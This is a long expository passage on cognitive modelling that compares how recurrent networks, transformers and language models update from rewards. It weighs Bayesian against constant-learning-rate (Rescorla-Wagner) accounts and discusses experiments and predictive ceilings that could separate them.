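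### Networks trained on changing games

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained small recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. On each trial, the network received its last action and the reward that followed. A model-free algorithm adjusted the network's weights to increase reward. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new games.

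In one set of games, the win rates of two machines changed quickly in some games and slowly in others, and the network had to infer from its rewards which kind of game it was playing. When the researchers fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model to the network's choices, the learning rate was higher in the fast-changing games. As a control, they fitted the same model to the choices of a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a constant rate of 0.5, and the fits recovered that rate in both kinds of game. They concluded that the network adjusted its own learning rate.

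The result shows that one network with fixed weights can produce different fitted rates in different games, but not that the network holds a rate and adjusts it. A player that estimated how quickly the machines were changing, and gave old outcomes less weight when change was fast, would produce the same fits. Adding a parameter for random lapses also improved the fit, which Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues took as a sign that the network's algorithm was not exactly Rescorla-Wagner.

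They also trained a network on a version of the two-step task with common transitions on 75% of trials. One room gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the rooms kept these rates throughout each 10-trial game. The network repeated choices in the planner's pattern, even though a model-free algorithm had trained it. The researchers noted that Akam and colleagues' work allowed other interpretations.

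The latent-state agent is especially plausible here. If each room is equally likely to be the good one at the start, a single win in the green room raises the odds that green is the good room to nine to one. The transitions never changed during training, so the network could have learned a fixed link between green and going right, like the one Akam and colleagues built into their agent by hand. A player that inferred the good room and used this link would make the best first choice on every trial without working out where either option leads, so even perfect performance on this version would not be evidence of planning.

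### Comparing internal states

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, also looked inside the networks. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four slot-machine tasks, each 20 steps long with a known Bayes-optimal solution. The trained networks' predictions were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones. On the slot-machine tasks, the researchers compared only the rewards earned, because several strategies can be optimal.

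To predict coin flips optimally, a player needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. Mikulik and colleagues gave a trained network and the optimal player the same sequences, then trained a second, smaller network to translate the first one's internal state into the optimal player's state. The translated states matched the real ones well, both in their values and in the outputs they led to. Translating in the opposite direction worked less well, because the outputs did not always match.

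They think this is because the trained networks store more information than they need. The optimal player is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in two different states, and no translator can turn one state into two. After 20 flips the optimal player has only 21 possible states, although there are about a million possible sequences.

However, on many tasks the states of untrained networks could be translated about as accurately as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that each sequence puts a large untrained network in a different state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence about what training produced, unless the outputs match too.

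### Unequal learning rates from equal updating

Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers on games whose win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the casino game, the two-rate model fitted the transformers' choices with an average posterior probability of 0.99, compared with 0.93 for Claude 1.3, and the rate for good news was again higher. When the transformers could also see what the other machine would have paid, the reversal for that machine was even stronger than Claude's. They also earned more than Claude or people did. The researchers took this as evidence that unequal updating is rational in these games.

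But fitting learning rates to Godara's Bayesian learner also gives unequal rates for wins and losses, even though the learner treats them alike. If the networks were close to Bayes-optimal, their unequal rates could also have come from equal updating.

Godara also works out why such a learner rarely switches machines. Suppose both machines pay half the time and the learner sees both outcomes on every trial. In Godara's equations, luck separates the two estimates, typically by 0.25 after two trials. After 20 trials the typical gap is 0.14, but each new outcome moves an estimate by only about 0.02, so the machine that is ahead tends to stay ahead. With a constant learning rate of 0.2, the gap settles at about 0.24 and each outcome moves an estimate by about 0.1, so the lead changes more often. A model with constant rates can switch as rarely as the Bayesian learner only if it gives less weight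 to bad news about the chosen machine and good news about the other one.

Claude and the trained networks both showed this pattern, possibly because both learn less from each outcome as evidence accumulates, and not because both favor good news. This explanation is untested, since Schubert and colleagues did not fit a model with a falling learning rate to either set of choices. When Godara refitted earlier data from people, a one-parameter Bayesian model had the lowest average BIC, 22.1, but a three-parameter biased model was close at 23.3. Godara declined to conclude that people are Bayesian.

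### Are language models Bayesian?

Researchers who train a small network know what games it has seen and can calculate the optimal strategy for them. They can't do this for a language model, so they test whether the model has properties that any Bayesian predictor must have, or compare it with a Bayesian learner on a simple problem.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether a model's average prediction stays the same when it extends the data with its own guesses. A Bayesian's should, because invented data contain no new information. This is called the martingale property. For example, after two wins and a loss, the Bayesian learner expects a win with probability 0.60. If it invents a win, its estimate rises to 4/6, and if it invents a loss, its estimate falls to 3/6. It invents wins 60% of the time, so the average is still 0.60.

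Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them fell outside it. When the data were normally distributed numbers, most of the models failed even on the shorter continuations. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

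They also pointed out that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, 22% of 25-step continuations will contain at least one error, and so will 63% of 100-step continuations. The failures on long sequences may therefore reflect how models generate text more than how they learn from the data they are given. This explanation is weaker for failures on short sequences.

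Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed open models real sequences of flips and read the probability of heads directly from the output. All the models initially gave heads a higher probability than tails, and for many of them, stating in the prompt that the coin was biased had little effect. Example flips worked better, and even three brought the predictions much closer to the true rate.

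In their main test of updating, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. An ordinary Bayesian learner, which gives every flip equal weight, did not match the models well. The researchers therefore multiplied the learner's counts of heads and tails by a discount factor before adding each new flip, so that older flips counted less. The discounted learner fitted some models almost perfectly. The best-fitting discount factor ranged from 0.31 for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 to 0.91 for an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B.

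A Bayesian learner with a discount is close to a Rescorla-Wagner learner, which has a constant learning rate. Each new flip moves the Bayesian learner's estimate a fraction of the way toward the outcome. That fraction is one over the total count, and with a discount of γ it settles at 1 − γ. The discount of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to a learning rate of 0.12, and Gemma's 0.31 corresponds to 0.69, so for Gemma the latest flip outweighs all the earlier ones combined. Without a discount, the hundredth flip would have a weight of about 0.01. Forgetting makes sense when a coin may change, as this one did, but the results support a constant learning rate about as well as they support Bayesian updating.

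The two studies don't contradict each other, because one tests predictions after invented data and the other after real data. The martingale test also can't distinguish a Bayesian learner from a constant-rate (Rescorla-Wagner) learner whose value is also its prediction. With a value of 0.60 and a learning rate of 0.2, an invented win raises the value to 0.68 and an invented loss lowers it to 0.48. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, these again average 0.60. Passing the test therefore doesn't favor the Bayesian learner over the Rescorla-Wagner one, and failing it counts against both.

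Changing the order of the data separates the constant-rate learner from the Bayesian learner. Starting from 0.5, the constant-rate learner ends at 0.48 after a win followed by a loss, and at 0.52 after a loss followed by a win. The Bayesian learner ends at 0.5 in both cases. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that language models' predictions can depend on the order of examples that have no meaningful order, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction. It argues that the average reduction in predictive accuracy can still be small, so researchers should measure how far a model departs from Bayesian prediction instead of asking whether it is Bayesian.

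*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the martingale failures look less general, but it does not settle the question. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers sampled separately from the model reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues stress that such stability is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian prediction. For example, a model that always repeated its last answer would be perfectly stable, and it would be a Rescorla-Wagner learner with a learning rate of 1.

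### What a Bayesian account leaves open

A Bayesian account, which belongs to Marr's computational level, can make predictions that a single fitted learning rate cannot. For example, it predicts that the fitted rate will fall in longer games and rise when the machines change faster. Tests of those predictions could support a functional claim about a network even if the network contains no learning rate.

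The account applies equally to the learner that counts wins and to the equivalent learner that adjusts a value by prediction errors, so it doesn't specify the steps. Because each learner could calculate the other's state, either would count as a match for the same trained network under Mikulik and colleagues' translation method. They describe the method as a comparison at the computational level.

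Gupta and colleagues likewise claim only that the models' predictions behave in a Bayesian way, not that the models are explicitly Bayesian. They tested one possible internal sign of the updating, the amount of attention Llama 3.1 8B gave to different parts of the sequence, and found almost no correlation with the quality of the estimates (R = 0.02 for one part and −0.03 for the other). That leaves open how the model combines the flips and whether it ever computes a prediction error.

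## Experiments designed to separate rival algorithms

Rival learning models make almost the same predictions in many slot-machine games, so researchers have to choose a game that separates them. The basic method is to simulate every model in many possible games and then run the game in which the models' choices differ most. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2024), in *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning*, automated this search. Their program varied how often each machine paid and simulated three models of how people balance trying new machines against returning to good ones. With the games it chose, researchers could identify the model behind a set of choices more reliably than with commonly used games. Schreiber, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing experimental design through Bayes factor design analysis*, describe a way to check, before collecting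 data, how strong the evidence from a planned slot-machine task is likely to be.

Even a well-chosen game separates rival algorithms only on some trials. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a game in which the winning machine becomes the losing one partway through. A model that just repeats its last choice with a fixed probability predicted choices reasonably well, although it cannot detect the switch. It differs from a real learner mainly in the trials right after the switch, and averaging over the whole game hides this difference.

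### Changing the order of rewards

Reordering the same outcomes changes the final value of a constant-rate learner but not that of a Bayesian learner who assumes a fixed win rate. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting value of 0.5, two wins followed by two losses take the constant-rate learner's value to 0.65, 0.755, 0.53 and finally 0.37. Two losses followed by two wins take it to 0.63, while the Bayesian learner ends at 0.5 in either order.

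If a second machine is worth 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 5, the constant-rate learner chooses the first machine with probability 0.34 after one order and 0.66 after the other. The Bayesian learner chooses it half the time after either order. On average, about 60 choices sampled after these two histories would favor the true model by 20 to 1, compared with 490 in the earlier example of 0.75 against 0.70.

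But a Bayesian learner who expects the machine to change is also sensitive to order. Suppose it assumes a 10% chance before each new trial that a new random win rate has replaced the old one. Late outcomes then count more, because they are more likely to have come from the current win rate:

| Learner | Value after win, win, loss, loss | Value after loss, loss, win, win |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate of 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
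| Bayesian, fixed win rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian, expects change | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The last two rows match, so an order effect rules out a Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed rate, but not one that expects change. The learner that expects change is a realistic candidate for transformers. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) found that transformers trained on sequences that switch at an unknown point predicted as well as the theoretically optimal methods.

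### Separating a learner that expects change

A learner that tracks changes should discard old evidence when it suspects one, so surprising outcomes should raise its learning rate. This rise is not decisive evidence that a learner tracks changes, as Heilbron and Meyniel (2019) showed in *Confidence resets reveal hierarchical adaptive learning in humans*. They simulated a learner that counts wins and losses and lets old counts fade at a fixed rate. Its apparent learning rate also rose after changes, though less, and its estimates correlated above 0.9 with those of a learner that tracks changes.

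A better test uses two machines that always change together. Suppose the prompt says that on one night in ten, the casino gives both machines new random win rates. On the first day, machine A loses all eight of its plays and machine B wins all eight. The second day's record contains only three plays, all on A. If A lost all three, a Bayesian learner that uses the prompt's information about the casino values B at 0.89. If A won all three, the win rates very likely changed overnight, so this learner values B at only 0.56. The constant-rate learner gives B the same value in both cases because B wasn't played on the second day. A version of it in which the values of unplayed machines fade would lower B's value equally in both cases.

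Heilbron and Meyniel ran an experiment of this kind with 23 people, who watched long sequences of two stimuli, A and B. Each stimulus had its own chance of being followed by itself, and both chances changed at the same unpredictable moments. After a run of A's that was surprising in context, people's confidence in their estimate for B fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 after an unsurprising run. In a second group, the two chances changed independently and the difference was no longer significant, so surprise alone does not explain the larger drop. The estimates for B did not move detectably, probably because many were already near 0.5. In the casino example, B's value starts at 0.9, so the effect should appear in the choices themselves.

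Measuring learning rate alone can also separate some algorithms. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports an experiment by Nassar and colleagues in which people's learning rate rose with surprise when jumps in the data lasted and fell with surprise when the jumps were one-off outliers. An algorithm with a constant learning rate would show neither pattern.

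In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model read 1,000 numbers centered on 300, followed by numbers centered on 700. The mean of its predictions moved quickly to the new level, but their variance rose sharply and took longer to settle. This result does not distinguish between two kinds of learner. A learner that infers a possible change would become uncertain in this way, but so would one with a fading record, because for a while its record would mix numbers near 300 with numbers near 700.

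### Reversals, devaluation and missing options

In the two-step task, researchers can occasionally reverse the transitions. The reward-as-cue and latent-state agents rely on fixed links between rooms and first choices, and a reversal makes those links wrong. A planner can adapt by updating its estimate of where each choice leads.

Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues built such a task for mice in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021). A mouse poked a top or bottom port, which lit up a left or right port that sometimes gave water. Each choice lit its usual side port on 80% of trials. The water probabilities and the transitions both changed in blocks that averaged 64 trials. Over 230,237 trials, 17 mice adapted somewhat faster when the transitions reversed than when the water probabilities did.

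The reversals also changed how planning appears in behavior. Planning usually produces an interaction between reward and transition, but the regression on the previous trial showed none (p = 0.79). The researchers therefore simulated a planner that has to learn the transitions. Its interaction was smaller than its other effects, but the planner tended to repeat a choice after any common transition, because the transition confirmed that the choice led where expected. The mice did this too, while a simulated model-free learner hardly did. Without the simulations, the missing interaction would have looked like evidence against planning. The best-fitting model combined planning with model-free learning, and it also needed forgetting and several kinds of repetition.

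Devaluing an outcome is an older test. An experimenter trains a rat to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water, lets it eat pellets until it is full, and then watches which lever it presses when neither lever delivers anything. A model-free learner keeps the value it stored for the pellet lever when it was hungry, so it presses that lever as before. A planner works out that the lever leads to food it no longer wants, so it presses that lever less. Akam and colleagues note that such tests give only a limited number of informative trials. With a language model, researchers can repeat the critical trial from the same record as often as they like.

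Devaluation can separate the two Rescorla-Wagner programs described earlier, although they make identical choices in the ordinary game. Suppose machine A pays in silver tokens and machine B in gold ones, and the learned values are 0.7 and 0.5. The experimenter then announces in the prompt that silver tokens are now worthless. A program that has stored only the two values has no record of which tokens produced them, so it still chooses A with probability 0.73. A program that rereads the record can count every silver token as zero and switch at once. A switch would therefore rule out a learner that relies on stored values alone, but it would not establish planning, because a language model could also switch by avoiding any machine whose line mentions silver.

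Removing a player's preferred option helps separate learned values from habit. If a player always chooses machine A, its choices look the same whether it values A most or just repeats its last choice. When A is unavailable, a player with learned values should take the next-best machine, while one that only repeats has no reason to prefer any of the others. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, disabling up to three of four buttons in each round.

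### Working memory and habit in people

Experiments that vary how many things a person must learn at once have seriously challenged a familiar model fit. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 people and found no evidence of standard reinforcement learning in a task where earlier models had credited it with much of the learning.

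In six of the datasets, people used feedback that was always truthful to learn which of three keys was correct for each of several pictures. The number of pictures in a block ranged from two to six, because working memory holds only a few items and should contribute less as the number grows. Earlier models used a Rescorla-Wagner process to explain the slower learning that working memory didn't account for.

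Collins used people's mistakes to distinguish between the explanations. Each picture had two wrong keys, so when someone pressed one, Collins could count how often that person had already tried each. A learner that lowers a key's value after an error should tend to press the wrong key it has tried less. People clearly did this when they had two or three pictures to learn. But in four of the five datasets with six-picture sets, people's mistakes in those sets no longer depended on their earlier mistakes. In two datasets, late mistakes in the larger sets even tended to repeat earlier ones.

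None of the models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning reproduced this pattern. They all predicted that people would still avoid their past errors with six pictures, even when the reinforcement-learning part ignored errors, because working memory still contributed some avoidance. Random choices could not explain the pattern either, since enough of them to hide the avoidance would have made people much less accurate than they were.

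Collins got a better match by replacing reinforcement learning with a habit-like process that strengthens the link between a picture and the pressed key whether the key was right or wrong. If every value and link starts at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1, one error lowers the key's value to 0.30 under reinforcement learning but raises its link to 0.40 under the habit process. With the inverse temperature of 25 that Collins used, reinforcement learning alone would then make that wrong key less than half as likely to be pressed as the other wrong key, while the habit process alone would make it about five times as likely. When many pictures weaken working memory, the habit process's tendency to repeat an old error can cancel working memory's tendency to avoid it.

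The model with working memory and habit fitted best in six datasets. A similar model fitted best in a seventh, where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

On its own, the habit process cannot learn which key is correct. But working memory leads a person to press the correct key more often, and the habit process then strengthens whatever the person presses most. Collins simulated this combination in an ordinary game with two slot machines, and the habit process developed preferences much like those of a reinforcement learner. It is hard to distinguish the two in this game because a player who makes a mistake has only one wrong option to choose.

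Most of the language-model studies described earlier had the model choose between two machines, so they have the same weakness. A habit of repeating choices is one of the explanations that Schubert and colleagues did not test. A game with one correct answer and at least two wrong ones would let researchers check whether a language model avoids errors it has already made. The effect of the number of items is harder to interpret. A language model has the whole record in its prompt, so a larger set does not strain its memory as it would a person's. But a larger set does make the record longer and put more text between outcomes for the same item.

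### Editing and replaying a record

Researchers can give a language model the same history thousands of times, changing one outcome or reordering the outcomes, and measure exactly how its choice probabilities change. They can test a person on each history only once, because the person remembers it.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers trained on slot-machine games. In theory, with unlimited training data, such a transformer should match Thompson sampling, a Bayesian strategy that chooses each machine with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The researchers edited 5,000 records of play in two ways that would not change Thompson sampling's choice probabilities. One edit sorted the plays from lowest to highest reward, and the other replaced each machine's rewards with random values around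 the same average. Both edits changed the transformers' choice probabilities in every version of the test, even for some networks that earned almost exactly as much as Thompson sampling.

Chen and colleagues also redesigned the network so that it could not detect order. Sorting then had no effect, but replacing the rewards still changed the choices, so sensitivity to order was not the main problem. With 5,000 records, even small differences are statistically significant. The tests reject only exact Bayesian behavior and don't identify the rule that the transformers use instead.

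An order effect in a language model might also arise without learning from reward. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how a network uses labeled examples in its prompt. Some attention heads favored examples near the end of the text, and other heads canceled that preference. Disabling 24 of the canceling heads made the network prefer whichever label came last. A researcher who saw only its choices could fit a high learning rate to them, even though the examples contained no rewards. Numbering the rounds and listing them out of order would help distinguish this bias from reward learning, because the bias depends on where an outcome appears in the text, not on when it happened.

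A reordering test needs a control task in which order should matter, because a model that ignores its prompt would pass any test of insensitivity to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes such a control, shuffling each record 50 times in two tasks, one with unrelated trials and one where each offer depended on the previous answer. Fine-tuned models were sensitive to order in the second task, as they should be.

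### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two learners can make the same prediction but respond differently to the next outcome. A Bayesian learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 after either one head in two tosses or twenty heads in forty. One more head raises the estimate to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this difference to measure how much evidence language models treat a belief as resting on. They call the current prediction the belief's content and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave models records with different proportions of heads, added the same new tosses to each, and measured how much the final answer depended on the old proportion (a) and on the new one (S). With m new tosses, the weight is:

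w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian learner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so w is 64. Because the weight is a ratio, it stays the same if all of a model's changes are too small by the same factor.

Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when the prompt listed them one by one, and as 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues selected lists and totals that produced nearly the same estimate in the six models they ran themselves, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the totals as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the totals. Only in Qwen3-32B did the estimate move about equally in both cases, and this no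 longer held when the question changed.

The weights can also be used to test for a constant learning rate. A constant-rate learner gradually discounts old outcomes, so its weight on the record levels off as the record gets longer. At a rate of 0.1 and with 16 new tosses, the weight would be about 2 for a record of 8 tosses and 3.6 for a record of 64. Qwen3-8B roughly fit this pattern, with weights of 3 to 7 at every length when Li and colleagues read its probability for the next toss. Qwen3.8-27B's weight instead grew from 2.5 for a record of 8 to 21 for a record of 64. With a record of 64, its weight also rose from 15 to 27 as the number of new tosses went from 8 to 32, whereas the weight of a constant-rate learner that started at 15 would fall to about 7.

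Even for Qwen3-8B, a learning rate alone does not explain the effect of new tosses. The effect S of 16 new tosses was 0.71 when they followed a record of 64 on a separate line, but only 0.08 when they continued the same line. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same change reduced S from 0.36 to zero. Any rule that depends only on the outcomes and their order, whether Bayesian or Rescorla-Wagner, would give the same answer with or without the line break.

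Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate their evidence again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a count. In a direct test on Llama-3.1-8B, they prevented everything after a record of 64 tosses from attending to the first 48. The last 16 positions had already processed the whole record, so a running value stored there would have survived. But the model's belief kept only about a third of its content and 29% of its weight. This favors rereading the record over storing a value, at least in this model.

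Writing out the totals changed the result. Three of the models did this when they reasoned in text before answering, and they then gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the prompt listed the tosses or gave only the totals. Among closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. A learning rate fitted to a model's direct answers may therefore be wrong for the same model when it reasons first.

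### What a separating experiment can miss

An experiment can rule out only the rivals that researchers thought of. Collins points out that a model with working memory, habit and reinforcement learning can also reproduce the pattern of errors. That model fitted worse than the one without reinforcement learning, but other tasks might reveal a contribution from reinforcement learning that this task did not. Heilbron and Meyniel likewise ruled out only the possibility that people rely entirely on a learner that ignores changes. Automated design has the same limit, because the game that best separates three models may not distinguish them from a fourth.

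Changing the task can also change the strategy. Akam and colleagues found "radically different" behavior when they compared their mouse task with a version whose transitions never reversed. The reversals may therefore have encouraged planning in animals that would otherwise have used a simpler rule. If so, the result does not explain their behavior in the original task. Heilbron and Meyniel raise a similar concern about their own study, where asking people how confident they were may have made them learn in a more sophisticated way.

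A change of wording alone can alter a language model's behavior. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, then showed it 16 tosses. The tosses did not change its answer when they asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but they did when the question was how probable heads was on the next toss. In that second case, the reported probability counted as much as 54 tosses. A Bayesian would use the same estimate to answer both questions. Researchers who add a sentence about resets or worthless tokens should therefore also run the prompt with a sentence of similar length that changes nothing in the game, and check that the model plays as it did without the added sentence.

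## How much of the predictable behavior a model captures

A well-designed experiment can show which of several models best predicts a player's choices, but even the best one may miss most of the pattern in them. Researchers usually score a model by its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. Suppose one learning model has a loss of 0.60 nats per choice and another has 0.55. The second predicts better, but if a third model could reach 0.10, neither of the first two is a good account of the choices. If no model could get below 0.54, the second has captured nearly all the predictable behavior.

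### The predictive ceiling

The predictive ceiling is the best prediction any model could make of a set of choices, given their randomness. If a player picks machine A with probability 0.9, no model can know in advance when it will pick B. The best model gives A a probability of 0.9 every time, and its average loss is the entropy of the player's choice:

−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.325 nats

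A model that always gives A a probability of 0.8 has a higher loss:

−(0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.362 nats

A coin-flip model has a loss of 0.693 nats. The best possible model lowers this by 0.368 and the wrong model by 0.331, so the wrong model captures 90% of the possible reduction.

Both models have an accuracy of 90%, because both treat A as the likelier choice. Pseudo-R² is the fraction by which a model reduces the loss of a baseline, here the coin-flip model. Its highest possible value in this case is only 0.53, so the wrong model's 0.48 is better than it looks.

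When researchers can read a language model's choice probabilities, they can calculate the ceiling exactly by taking the entropy after each history and averaging the results. Averaging the probabilities first gives the wrong answer. Suppose the player picks A with probability 0.99 after half of the histories and 0.81 after the other half. It still picks A 90% of the time overall, but the lowest possible loss is now 0.271, and a model that always gives A a probability of 0.9 captures only 87% of the possible gain.

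This works only if the language model answers directly. If it reasons in text first, its choice depends partly on what it happens to write, and the probabilities after the reasoning may be close to 0 or 1. Researchers then need the average probability over all the reasoning it might have written, which they can estimate only by running the same prompt many times.

The sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, also changes the lowest possible loss. Halving the temperature squares the odds of choosing A, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. The lowest possible loss then falls from 0.325 to 0.066, even though the network computes the same logits. Raw losses at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

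At temperature 0, the prompt completely determines the choice, so the ceiling is perfect prediction. Suppose a fitted rule predicts 90% of the choices correctly and gives each prediction a probability of 0.9. Its loss is again 0.325, but here all of it is misfit. The fitted inverse temperature then reflects how often the rule is wrong, not any randomness in the player. If the rule got every choice right, the best-fitting inverse temperature would be infinite.

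In Schubert and colleagues' temperature-0 study of Claude 1.3, the two-rate model's advantage of about 0.05 nats per choice doesn't show how far the model was from perfect prediction. The best achievable prediction may be slightly less than perfect, because *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* found that language models running on a company's servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0.

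### Estimating the ceiling when the probabilities are hidden

With a closed model, researchers can submit the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. If the true probability of an answer is 0.9, the estimate from a hundred responses has a standard error of 0.03. The entropy calculated from those responses is too low by about 0.005 nats on average, which makes the choices look slightly more predictable than they are.

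Repetition is less informative with people. In an earlier experiment, people played identical slot-machine games more than once, and some of the variation in their choices was consistent between repetitions, but much was not. However, *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that what people had done in other games could still have influenced their choices.

If only a record of choices is available, researchers usually estimate how predictable the behavior is with a neural baseline. This is a flexible network trained to predict each choice from the history before it, without built-in values or learning rates, and tested on choices it has not seen. If it predicts much better than a learning model, the learning model is missing something predictable. The behavior may be more predictable than the baseline shows, because a better network or more data might reveal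 further patterns.

Luo and colleagues used this method on 1,392 people who had played the Horizon Task. In each game, people make four forced plays on two slot machines and then choose freely, either once or six times. Exploring is more useful when six free choices remain, and people's first free choice is harder to predict in those games. The standard three-parameter model treats this difference as greater decision noise. Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could find a pattern in that noise.

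The standard model had a pseudo-R² of 0.217, and seven neural networks reached 0.312 to 0.385. It therefore captured at most 56% of what was predictable (0.217/0.385). However, the networks picked the right option only about two percentage points more often, so some of their advantage may have come from better-judged confidence rather than new patterns.

The first choice was about six points harder to predict in the long games than in the short ones, even for networks given the player's identity. The difference appeared in people's first game, and giving the networks information from earlier games did not remove it. Luo and colleagues concluded that much of this exploration is random, but acknowledged that the remaining difference does not prove it, since the choices might have depended on unrecorded factors such as where people were looking or how bored they were.

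In *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024) tried to separate randomness from misfit for individual players of the two-step task. They simulated 100 players with each of three models. For each set of players, a recurrent network predicted the choices better than any model except the one that had produced them. They then imagined a lab that knew only one of the three models. Whenever the network predicted a player better than that model did, the lab would conclude that the player was using some other strategy. It would have classified 86% of the players correctly, compared with 70% if it had used a simpler regression instead of the network.

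Ger and colleagues also applied the method to 54 people. The network predicted better on average than Daw and colleagues' hybrid of model-free learning and planning, so the hybrid missed some of the predictable behavior. People with lower IQ scores were less predictable, but the network's advantage over the hybrid was no larger for them than for others. Ger and colleagues provisionally concluded that these people chose more randomly, not that the hybrid described them less well. But the test sessions took place about 6 and 18 months after the first session, and a change of strategy in between would also have looked like randomness.

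These figures describe people, so they don't measure how predictable a language model is. But the method also works for language models, and it suits them better because they don't get bored or look away, and they can produce as many choices as a neural baseline needs. With an open model, researchers could also measure how far such baselines fall short by training one on recorded choices and comparing its loss with the exact entropy of the model's choices.

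### What the missing predictions can reveal

When a neural baseline predicts behavior better than a learning model does, the learning model is missing something, but the gap doesn't show what. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues identified what was missing by relaxing a learning model's assumptions one at a time. Their data came from 862 people who repeatedly chose among four options, with rewards between 1 and 100 points that drifted during the game.

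They started with the best conventional model they could find, which had six parameters. It learned by prediction errors and also had terms for forgetting and for repeating choices. They then replaced its equations with small neural networks, at first keeping the same structure and later letting more information in:

| Model | What can affect the value of the chosen option | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
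| Best conventional model | Its old value and the latest reward, by a fixed formula | 60.6% |
| Same structure, learned formula | Its old value and the latest reward, by any formula | 60.8% |
| Context added | The values of the other options as well | 65.4% |
| Memory added | The latest reward and a flexible memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the history | 68.3% |

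All scores are for people whose data were not used to fit the models. Random guessing would score 25%, so the conventional model achieved 82% of the unrestricted network's improvement over guessing.

The second row shows that a flexible fit can mislead. When the network could learn any formula for updating a value, it learned one very close to the conventional rule, and its predictions were no better. This did not confirm that people use the rule, because the model with a memory predicted far better without computing prediction errors. That model turns each reward directly into a new value, in a way that depends on what it remembers of earlier rewards. The conventional rule was the best formula only under the assumption that a single stored value holds everything a person has learned about an option.

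Simulations showed some of what the conventional model had missed. People were more likely to stay with an option if its reward had just risen (say, from 40 points to 60) than if it had just fallen (say, from 80 to 60), even though a running average is higher in the second case. The model with a memory reproduced this preference, while the conventional model showed the opposite one.

Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, so part of the networks' advantage might come from recognizing different types of people. Their further analyses suggest that this does not explain the main result. The problem would be smaller in a study of one language model, because every game comes from the same weights.

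Their method would also test a common assumption in the language-model studies. Schubert and colleagues, for example, assumed in both of their models that a machine's value summarizes its past. Comparing such models with a memory model would show whether that assumption reduces accuracy.

### Searching for a readable model

A neural baseline can be as hard to interpret as the player it predicts, so researchers have started using language models to search for short programs that predict equally well. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to do this for the rock-paper-scissors games described earlier.

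The search started from a program that gave each move a probability of one third. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash received an existing program, some others for comparison and their scores, and proposed changes. The system then fitted the new program's parameters (at most ten) and scored it on how well it predicted unseen games and how simple its code was. The researchers kept the programs that no other program beat on both counts, and the simple programs they chose to study scored within 0.005 of the best.

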